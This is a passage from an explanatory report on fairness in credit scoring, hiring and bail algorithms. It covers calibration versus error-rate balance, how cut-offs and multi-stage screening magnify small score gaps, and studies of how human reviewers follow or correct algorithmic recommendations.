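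Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points from the same change. Better information revealed more good borrowers among them, but it also exposed risky ones whom lenders had been approving by mistake. This estimate is less reliable, because the exams had a weaker effect on lending to low-income people.

Both estimates come from a simulation that changes only precision. It assumes bell curves, perfectly competitive lenders and unchanged interest rates, and its estimates of marginal risk come from people refinancing a home. It is good evidence that noise matters a great deal to minority mortgage applicants, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of one half. Even if that figure is right, the rest of the gap would remain, and some of it reflects real differences in how often people fall behind on payments.

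### Large gaps between files of similar length

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) used better data on those differences. It linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, which provided their self-reported race, their parents' income and the county where they grew up. It used a newer score, VantageScore 4.0, and credit records from every fourth year between 2004 and 2020.

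Thin files explained little of the gap in the general population. By age 30, 91% of Americans had a credit file, including 94% of Black people and 93% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average and white 30-year-olds had 11, yet their scores were 97 points apart. The gap was 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60.

| Group | Average score in 2020 | At least 90 days late in the past four years, at age 30 | At least 90 days late in the next four years, among people scoring 650 |
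|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | 52% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 740 | 20% | 43% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 630 | 62% | 54% |

Lenders generally class credit scores above 660 as prime and scores of 600 or below as subprime. The median score was 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans, so the typical Black borrower was barely above the subprime range. Class doesn't account for the gap. Among people aged 35 to 42, Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th.

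Late payments explained about 65% of the credit score gap between young Black and white adults. Parents can help a child's score by adding the child to their own credit card, but that explained at most 12% of the gap, and the age and type of a person's first account explained about 1%. The late payments were often small. The most common kind was an unpaid bill sent to debt collectors, typically for a phone, television, electricity or gas, and people with such debts owed about $984 on average. Medical bills were the next most common. Many young adults had damaged their scores before they ever had a mortgage or a car loan.

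### Two tests of fairness with opposite answers

The last column of the table tests calibration, since a calibrated score would give every group the same figure. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. The score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers relative to white borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found the same pattern by parental income and home county, and it was strongest among people in their early to mid-twenties, whose files hold the least history.

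VantageScore's own check in 2022 had found no such difference. The company didn't know individual borrowers' race, so it compared ZIP codes with different racial make-ups. Bakker and colleagues repeated that comparison and also found no difference, but it had hidden a difference that appeared when they used each person's own race.

By this test, the score favours the groups with lower scores. A perfectly calibrated score would widen the gap between Black and white Americans from about 100 points to about 130, according to Bakker and colleagues.

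Error-rate balance instead requires that people who will repay are equally likely to be turned down, whatever their group. On this test, the same score disadvantages Black borrowers. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, Horwich (2026) reports figures from an earlier version of the research for 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after the scoring date. Among them, Black people's scores were on average more than 30 points lower than white people's, and Hispanic people's were 13 points lower. A lender who applies one cut-off to everyone will usually turn away a larger share of reliable Black applicants than of reliable white applicants. The score difference shrinks by more than half by middle age but doesn't disappear.

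The disagreement with Blattner and Nelson is partly about calibration. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the noise study as finding no calibration gap among mortgage applicants. In the 2021 version, Blattner and Nelson did find one, and their simulations showed that noise alone could produce it if the groups' underlying risks differed. The lender's formula shows how, since the same signal of 1 gave an estimate of 0.45 in a group with a mean of 0 and 0.18 in a group with a mean of −0.5. A score that ignores group membership is the same for both, so people in the second group will default more often than their scores predict.

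Blattner and Nelson's simulation suggests that better information could bring many more minority applicants a mortgage, but Bakker and colleagues think that changes to credit scoring can do little to close the gaps between groups' scores, because those gaps already understate the differences in later payments. They disagree partly because they studied different people and different debts. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, who are a select group, and counted defaults on credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans, whereas the census-linked study also counted phone bills. A person who lets a phone bill go to collectors won't necessarily stop paying a mortgage. Both findings can also be true, since a group can contain many good borrowers whom lenders fail to recognise and still fall behind more often on average.

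### Why a score can rarely pass both tests

The conflict between the tests first drew wide attention in criminal justice. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, by the news organisation ProPublica, investigated COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who weren't charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant the same thing for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

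Both sides' figures were correct. Soon afterwards, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score can't satisfy both kinds of test when groups have different rates of the outcome, unless it predicts perfectly. Horwich notes that the result also applies to credit scores.

Suppose a lender uses a credit score to sort 1,000 people from each of two groups into a low-risk bin, where 10% default, and a high-risk bin, where 50% default. These rates are the same for both groups, so the score is calibrated. In group A, 75% of people are in the low-risk bin and 25% are in the high-risk bin. In group B, the shares are reversed. The lender rejects everyone in the high-risk bin.

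| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the low-risk bin | 750 | 250 |
| of whom default | 75 | 25 |
| People in the high-risk bin, whom the lender flags | 250 | 750 |
| of whom default | 125 | 375 |
| All people who don't default | 800 | 600 |
| of whom the lender flags | 125 | 375 |
| Share of non-defaulters flagged | 15.6% | 62.5% |

Among people who would have repaid, those in group B are four times as likely to be turned down as those in group A, even though the lender applies one rule to everyone and its risk estimates are correct for both groups. Approving people who go on to default is more common in group A, where the lender approves 75 of the 200 people who default, compared with 25 of 400 in group B.

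Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), wrote the relationship as a formula:

share of non-defaulters flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Here p is the group's default rate, v is the share of flagged people who default, and d is the share of defaulters whom the lender flags. In the example, v is 0.5 for both groups, so the formula gives 0.2 / 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 = 15.6% for A and 0.4 / 0.6 × 1 × 0.9375 = 62.5% for B. If two groups have the same v and d but different p, the left-hand side must differ between them.

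The lender could turn down reliable borrowers at the same rate in both groups by approving three-quarters of the applicants in group B's high-risk bin. This would give loans to about 280 more people who repay and about 280 more who default. The lender would also treat people with the same risk differently, because it would still turn down everyone in group A's high-risk bin.

Noisy data can make error rates differ between groups even when the groups are equally risky. In the first worked example, the lender's estimates were calibrated and both groups had the same average quality, yet the lender was much less likely to approve reliable applicants in group B. Better data could remove that disparity completely. When default rates differ, better data can reduce the number of reliable people lenders refuse, but some gap in error rates will remain as long as predictions are imperfect. A regulator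 therefore can't tell from an error-rate gap alone whether to look for missing data or for the causes of default.

### Where the missed payments come from

Differences in income explain only a small part of the gap in late payments between young Black and white adults. Average income over five years accounted for about 15% of the gap, and very detailed income histories accounted for 19%. When Bakker and colleagues added survey data on wealth for about 7,200 people, the share rose to 33%. Large gaps remained among people who had earned more than $300,000 in each of the five years.

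The researchers treat these figures as upper limits because they assume that other factors that help people repay also tend to go with higher income. Yearly income data don't show whether someone went a month without wages or how many relatives depend on their salary. In the team's own online survey of 702 young adults, Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment than white respondents with similar education and home counties. The difference fell to 2 points once the researchers accounted for how much money respondents gave to family and friends, how much they could borrow from them, and how often someone asked them for help. The sample was small, and frequent requests may simply reflect a shortage of money across a person's whole circle, though that would still be significant for a debate about inherited disadvantage.

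The evidence on childhood is stronger. Bakker and colleagues studied about five million people whose families had moved between counties once, comparing those who moved at different ages. The longer children had lived in a county where people usually pay on time, the more likely they were to do so as adults. Moves before birth or after about age 25 made no difference to the pattern. When a family moved to a county with better repayment, the younger sibling, who spent more of childhood there, was less likely than the older one to fall behind on payments later.

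The researchers estimate from this that childhood exposure accounts for about 52% of the differences between home counties. Adult income explained only about a tenth of the effect, and scores on tests of financial knowledge also explained little. Children seemed to pick up specific local habits, since people who grew up where residents often fell behind on car loans were especially likely to do the same. The researchers tentatively suggest that families and neighbours pass on ways of handling money, perhaps in response to the lenders and hardships around them.

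The 52% estimate concerns counties, not the share of the racial gap that childhood causes. The evidence on race is more limited. When Black and white children grew up in counties with smaller racial gaps in repayment, the gap between them as adults was smaller in proportion to the time they had spent there. Part of the racial gap therefore probably begins in childhood too. A credit file can accurately record an adult's payments and still partly reflect where that adult's parents could afford, or were allowed, to live.

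### Whether an accurate score can be unfair

On one view, the score is not at fault because the risk it measures is real. A lender who ignores that risk will make loans that fail, leaving borrowers in debt, pursued by collectors and with a worse credit file than before. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the differences in access to credit are consistent with lenders responding rationally to how often people fall behind on payments. They would direct help to children and young adults, for example through financial coaching. Cash alone may not be enough, because in an experiment they cite, $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquencies.

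A critic can accept all of this and still object to how individuals are treated. At a score of 650, 39% of Black borrowers did not fall seriously behind in the next four years. A lender who refuses the whole group misjudges these borrowers even if it is right about the average, and without credit they have fewer ways to prove the lender wrong. The lender could instead respond to the risk by offering a smaller loan or asking for other evidence, such as a record of rent payments.

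The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman makes a deeper objection in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) and related work. One of her examples is insurers that charged battered women more or refused to cover them. The insurers' predictions were sound, because a woman with a violent partner is more likely to be hurt or killed. But the violence was a wrong done to her, and the insurer made its effects worse by treating her injury as a reason to charge her more. Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an injustice, even if they had no part in the original wrong and intend no harm. A strong enough business need could outweigh that reason.

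On this argument, a lender compounds an injustice when it refuses credit to someone because of missed payments that resulted from, say, housing segregation. The argument assumes that the prediction is accurate, so the lender cannot defend the refusal by showing that its score is accurate.

It is hard to know when the argument applies. An insurer could tell that a woman's extra risk came from her partner's violence, but a lender looking at an unpaid phone bill can't tell whether it resulted from segregation, bad luck or carelessness. The research on home counties can't establish the cause for any one borrower. A lender who overlooks the bill may also pass the cost of extra defaults on to its other customers, some of whom will have suffered injustices too. A weaker form of Hellman's argument still holds. Lenders have a reason to look for other evidence before they refuse someone, and the public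 has a reason to share the cost when there isn't enough evidence.

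## How cut-offs and successive stages enlarge small differences in scores

A cut-off can turn a small difference between two groups' average scores into a large difference in who gets the job, the loan or the apartment. The stricter the cut-off, the larger the relative difference. Later stages of screening can enlarge the difference further, although they sometimes partly reverse it.

### One gap and three cut-offs

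Suppose that scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and that B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This gap is small enough that if an employer drew one applicant at random from each group, the one from B would score higher 44% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether the gap comes from biased labels, missing information or a real difference in circumstances.

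The employer applies one cut-off to everyone. The table shows the results for three levels of selectivity.

| Share of A accepted | Cut-off, in standard deviations above A's average | Share of B accepted | Impact ratio | Acceptances B loses per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 42.1% | 0.84 | 793 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 6.9% | 0.69 | 308 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.58% | 0.58 | 42 |

The process in the first row passes the four-fifths rule, but it fails once the employer accepts fewer than about 36% of group A, even though nobody's score has changed.

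The reason is the shape of the bell curve, whose height at a distance z from the average is proportional to e^(−z²/2). A score that is x standard deviations above A's average is x + 0.2 above B's. If the groups are the same size, dividing one height by the other gives:

people in B for each person in A with that score = e^(−0.2x − 0.02)

At A's average score, there are 98 people from B for every 100 from A. There are 80 at one standard deviation above that average, 66 at two and 54 at three. The impact ratio averages these figures over everyone above the cut-off, so it falls as the employer raises the cut-off.

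The last column shows the opposite trend because a very selective process offers few places, so an impact ratio of 0.58 can mean far fewer lost places than a ratio of 0.84. The disparity in such a process is also harder to detect. The expected gap in the first row would be statistically significant with about 300 applicants from each group, while the gap in the last row would require about 3,300.

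An agency that investigates the people with the worst scores sets its cut-off at the low end of the distribution. If that cut-off flags 1% of group A, it will flag about 1.7% of group B.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If high scores thin out more slowly, the ratio falls less and may level off. Differences in spread also affect the ratio. If B had the same average as A but a spread 10% smaller, the impact ratio would be 1 when the employer accepts half of A and 0.49 when it accepts 1%. An auditor who compared only the groups' average scores would miss this disparity. Thin credit files can reduce spread in this way, since they pull a lender's estimates towards the average.

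Scores can also magnify a bias by influencing whose application gets a closer look. *On the Magnification of Small Biases in Hiring* (2019) models a board that must choose a chief executive and can spend effort learning about each candidate. The board does best by studying the candidates unequally, which gives them unequal chances, and an infinitesimal preference for one candidate is enough to decide who benefits. The favourite may win most often even if the board initially believes she is the weaker candidate, and the tendency to hire favourites grows with the importance of the post. This is a theoretical result about one board, but a ranked list that determines which files a recruiter opens could plausibly have a similar effect.

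### Several stages in a row

Employers seldom hire on a single score. Suppose that 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job with four stages, perhaps a résumé filter, an online test, a recorded interview and a final interview. At each stage the employer passes 50% of the remaining applicants from A and 45% of those from B, an impact ratio of 0.9.

| | Remaining from A | Remaining from B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
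|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After stage 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| After stage 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| After stage 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage passes it. The stage ratios always multiply to give the overall ratio, provided that each one counts only the people who reached that stage. The assumption here is that the ratio stays at 0.9 after earlier stages have filtered the applicants. That would happen if, within each group, passing one stage had no bearing on a person's chance of passing the next.

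Gaps don't compound like this when the stages measure the same thing. Suppose an employer first accepts the top half of group A, then raises the cut-off on the same score to keep only the group's top 10%. The overall ratio is 0.69, the same as with the stricter cut-off alone. Multiplying it by the first stage's ratio of 0.84 would count the same gap twice.

A later stage can also offset an earlier one. Suppose groups A and B are equally skilled, but a faulty first test marks everyone in B down by 0.2 standard deviations and has no other error. The employer passes half of A and 42% of B. A second test then measures skill perfectly, and the employer accepts anyone skilled enough to be in the top 10% of either group. The first test removed only people who would have failed the second, so 10% of each group gets through and the overall ratio of pass rates is 1. The second test alone would seem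 to favour B, because it passes 24% of B's remaining applicants and 20% of A's.

The offset depends on the order of the tests. If the faulty test had been the strict one, it would have excluded nearly a third of the people in B who deserved a place, and no later test could have readmitted them. An employer with thousands of applicants has good reason to make the first, automated stage strict.

When the whole process has an adverse impact, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines call for examining each stage separately. In the four-stage example, no stage has a ratio below 0.9. That could be a problem for a rejected applicant who sues, because they have to identify a particular practice as the cause. The requirement to identify a practice comes from the statute, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, so withdrawing the guidelines would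 not remove it. A significance test would help the applicant, because the example has so many applicants that the gap is statistically significant at every stage.

### A small rating bias in a promotion hierarchy

A career in a large company is a series of selection stages. Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996), in *Male-Female Differences*, simulated the effect of a slight bias in men's favour over many rounds of promotion. According to a summary by the University of Rhode Island, the bias initially accounted for only 1% of the variance, yet the top ranks ended up 65% male.

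A bias that explains 1% of the variance in ratings produces a gap about as large as the one in the cut-off example. If there are equal numbers of men and women and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, each group's average is 0.1 standard deviations from the overall average. The variance due to the group difference is the square of 0.1, or 0.01, which is 1% of a total variance of 1.

Two of the original researchers later worked on a simulation of three more realistic companies, with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007, *Simulating Gender Stratification*). Women's share of posts generally fell towards the top, and more than half of the lowest-level managers were women because bias kept them from being promoted. Women held a larger share of senior posts in small companies because fewer rounds of promotion separated the bottom from the top.

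Even a bias of 5% left more women in the upper levels than the researchers' target of 17%. Rating bias had a larger effect when they combined it with other barriers, such as the division between line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it. By itself, this division reduced women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Together with the 5% bias, it reduced the share to 5% in the large company and 10% in the small one.

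An independent replication narrowed the original claim. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) found that the simulated advantage for men takes decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. It also requires that the gap in average ratings stays constant, that ratings vary equally among men and among women, and that people leave at a low, steady rate for reasons unrelated to performance. The bias had less effect when more people left or when departures depended more on performance. Differences in spread often mattered more than differences in averages, as in the cut-off arithmetic. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

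These simulations show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they can't establish how much of the shortage of senior women comes from biased ratings. The replication suggests those assumptions are hard to meet in a human workplace, where managers and their habits change over the decades. Some of them fit automated hiring better, because an applicant can go through four screening stages in a few weeks and a model that nobody updates will apply the same scoring gap every time.

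### Consistent and scattered errors

Suppose 100 recruiters each read 100 applications, half from each group, and accept about half. Each recruiter misjudges group B a little, some too harshly and some too leniently, and their errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, their average across n recruiters is typically about 0.2 / √n in size, or 0.02 for 100 recruiters. About 40 too many or 40 too few of the 5,000 applicants from group B would then get through.

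Suppose one model scores all 10,000 applications and gives group B scores that are 0.2 too low. It repeats this error on all 5,000 group B applications, and the group loses about 400 acceptances. Doubling the number of applications doubles the loss, because no lenient recruiter offsets the error.

Recruiters' errors do not cancel out completely. With a cut-off that accepts 1% of group A, scattered errors would slightly raise group B's acceptance rate, to about 1.1%, because lenient recruiters let in more people than harsh ones keep out. A good applicant rejected by a harsh recruiter is also not helped when a lenient one accepts someone less deserving.

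Human errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If all 100 recruiters underrate group B by 0.1 on average, hiring another 900 who share that prejudice will not remove it. A model trained on their past decisions would tend to average out their individual quirks and keep the shared prejudice, much as the program at St George's copied its admissions panel. Whether automation makes matters worse therefore depends partly on how much human recruiters differ.

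Defenders of automated screening can reply that a consistent error is easier to find and correct, and a simple calculation supports this. If a recruiter is too harsh on group B by 0.2 and has read 50 applications from each group, the expected gap in acceptance rates gives a test statistic of 0.8, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The same error in a model that has read 5,000 applications from each group gives about 8. An employer could find the model's error in an afternoon and correct it once. To correct the recruiters, it would have to identify the harsh ones from small samples and then persuade each of them to change.

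But a gap in acceptance rates, even in a large sample, doesn't show whether the model is wrong about group B or the groups really differ. Finding out requires a measure of the outcome that doesn't share the errors in the training labels, such as the records of illness in the health-cost study.

Correcting a model also comes too late for people it has already turned away. HR Exchange Network's *Equal Opportunity Or Affirmative Action?* describes a promotion simulation in which removing the bias seemed to restore balance at the lower levels of a company but did much less among its executives. Companies that promote from within choose executives from people who were promoted earlier, some of them while the bias was still in effect.

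## What human decision makers change

A biased model makes a group worse off only if the people it replaces were fairer and nobody corrects its scores. Human decisions are often unequal too, so automation can narrow or widen the gap between groups. Reviewers sometimes correct a biased score, but they may also accept it, or overrule scores in ways that add to a marginalised group's disadvantage.

### Discrimination in ordinary hiring

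*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that measured hiring discrimination using invented applicants. From 2019 to 2021, the researchers sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and planned to send four pairs of applications for each job. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a consistent difference in employers' responses must come from the names.

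Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the sample is too large for chance to plausibly explain the gap. Applicants over 40 also heard back less often, by 0.6 percentage points.

The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost to racial discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce no more than about one false positive among them.

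Some companies also favoured men and others favoured women, but these biases cancelled out across the market, leaving an average gap close to zero. Racial bias did not cancel out, because few if any companies favoured Black names. A Black applicant could still do better by applying to the less biased companies, but that option would disappear if every company adopted the same biased model.

Many large employers already screen applications automatically, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare humans with software. The racial gap varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others. Companies that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps, which suggests that consistent procedures can reduce discrimination with or without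 a model. Because the experiment gave Black and white applicants equivalent histories, it doesn't measure any disadvantage from unequal schooling or careers, which a model can pick up without seeing a name.

### The case for algorithms in bail decisions

Bail allows a closer comparison, because courts record both the judge's decision and what released defendants did next. A bail judge sets the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial, and is supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the nearly random assignment of judges to cases in New York City to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants. It attributes two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions and the remaining third to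 differences in risk.

The best-known claim that an algorithm could do better than judges also comes from New York. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated bail decisions based on predicted risk. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, while also reducing racial disparities. The simulation assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, but in practice judges make them and can ignore the score.

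Many judges depart from the recommendations of risk tools. In Kentucky, the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the state's tool, but it rose by only 4, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

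Judges can be right to ignore a score if they have important information that the model lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in another American city, using decisions from 2016 to 2020. Only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the economics research organisation NBER.

A risk assessment score can help a marginalised group even when judges make the decisions. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after a court system adopted such a score. The score led judges to release more people without requiring money and to detain fewer, and poor defendants seemed to account for most of the change. Violent reoffending did not increase, though there were signs of a small rise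 in other offences.

### Judges who followed the same advice unequally

Kentucky also shows how discretion can widen a racial gap. Its risk score added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions about matters such as earlier convictions, missed court dates and housing. Before June 2011, judges could learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but received no advice about what to do. A new law then recommended that they not require defendants at low or moderate risk to put up money to leave jail, known as money bail. The scoring formula stayed the same.

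*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analysed 142,089 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. The recommendation raised the share of defendants spared money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and by 9.4 points among Black defendants. Before the change, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores alike. Afterwards, white defendants with these scores were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

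Albright also calculated that if the recommendation had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, nearly three times as large. Even the smaller gap may be unfair, since the scores count convictions and missed court dates, which may reflect unequal policing or poverty. Black defendants still benefited from the law, but less than white defendants did.

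Most of the racial difference that Albright found was between judges, rather than in how individual judges treated Black and white defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The Intercept had reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which might suggest that individual judges gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt.

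Judges with a larger share of Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a response about 4 points weaker. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who followed the recommendation. A statewide racial gap can therefore grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, which makes this a case of structural discrimination.

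Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges in racially mixed places may have felt less protected. The evidence for this explanation is limited, and the link with the racial mix is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

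The law also told judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so part of the change may come from the predictions rather than the advice. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that the advice alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. The earlier version reported 50%.

### Reviewers who repeat a biased recommendation

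Kentucky's judges often resisted advice, but people screening résumés in the *No Thoughts Just AI* experiment (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) mostly followed it. The researchers recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them, covering eight high-status and eight low-status jobs. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

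Two of the five candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded decisions that included him. Anyone paying attention therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants first worked without advice and then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. Some recommendations were neutral, some were moderately biased, and some always favoured one group. The moderate bias either matched the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed it. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates.

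| Recommendation | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Usually favours white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Usually favours the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favours white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
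| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. The advice influenced them about as strongly when it favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, so they weren't just using it to justify their own prejudices.

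Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI always favoured the other group for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

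Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies that rely on a human in the loop don't deal with this problem, and cites similar findings in medical diagnosis. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) expects the same of government fraud examiners, who may lean too heavily on a risk score under pressure, but he offers no new data.

The four main candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and they had no real job to fill. The results show how people choose between equally good candidates, but not whether they would reject a clearly better one on an AI system's recommendation. Still, an employer with hundreds of adequate applicants makes many choices between similar candidates, and a consistent bias in those choices can exclude a lot of people.

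### A child-protection tool that improved decisions

The strongest evidence that a score can improve human decisions comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers at the county's child welfare agency discuss new reports of possible abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. They investigate about 30%.

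The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Child-protection agencies make these placement decisions, so the placement label could carry their biases. The model relied mainly on the family's earlier contact with the agency and did not use race or any information about the new allegation.

Over 17 months, the researchers randomly divided 4,681 children into two groups by household. Teams could see the scores for only one group, and they consulted them in at least 73% of the cases where they were available. The trial measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on whom the agency chose to investigate. It combined six measures into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and diagnosed maltreatment.

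Access to the scores reduced the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, but this drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell by 60%, but the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance.

Harm seemed to decrease most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, all of whom had been worse off without the tool. The gaps between groups shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

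The tool may also have spared some Black families an unnecessary investigation. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when the tool was used. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller.

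With the scores, the teams carried out no more investigations overall and did not focus more on high-scoring children, but they investigated more of the children who were in danger. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, but notes from their meetings suggest that a summary of the family's history left them freer to discuss what had changed and how serious the new allegation was. The benefits were greatest in complex cases.

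Grimon and Mills also estimated that the algorithm alone would probably have protected children less well, and would have subjected Hispanic and low-income families to more investigation than the workers did. The workers and the algorithm each seem to have corrected some of the other's bias.

### When a reviewer corrects a score

A reviewer needs relevant information that the model lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, whereas the participants in the résumé experiment had no reason to prefer any of the four main candidates. But extra information isn't always enough. The doctors in the health-cost study knew their patients, yet did little to correct the scores. One possible reason for the difference is that the Colorado workers had been told what the score left out. Before the trial, they practised on examples in which the score and the allegation conflicted.

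Time per case probably matters, but none of these studies randomly varied it. The résumé screeners had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match ordinary practice. The Colorado teams also worked quickly, but several people shared the work and the tool saved them some searching.

Evidence from Denmark suggests that recruiters choose candidates more fairly when they deliberate more. Recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, look for candidates to contact about each vacancy. They first see a list from an AI system, which they can check or skip, and then search a database that hides names, photos and gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the resulting lists for 58,765 jobs. Recruiters who searched alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and their lists became fairer with more deliberation.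 The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions and then searched for others. However, recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how hard the job was to fill, so differences between jobs could explain some of the result. Kaya works for Jobindex.

The Danish recruiters could add people the AI had missed, but many reviewers have less power to correct a rejection. Recruiters who read only the applications a model accepts can't help anyone it wrongly rejected, however fair they are.

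Incentives also push reviewers towards harsher decisions. As Camner McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would not have committed one. Lenders and recruiters face a similar problem, since a bad loan or hire is easier to notice than a good applicant who was rejected. If staff may overrule a model in either direction but are held accountable only for lenient mistakes, they have more reason to add refusals than to reverse them.

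## One vendor's algorithms across many employers

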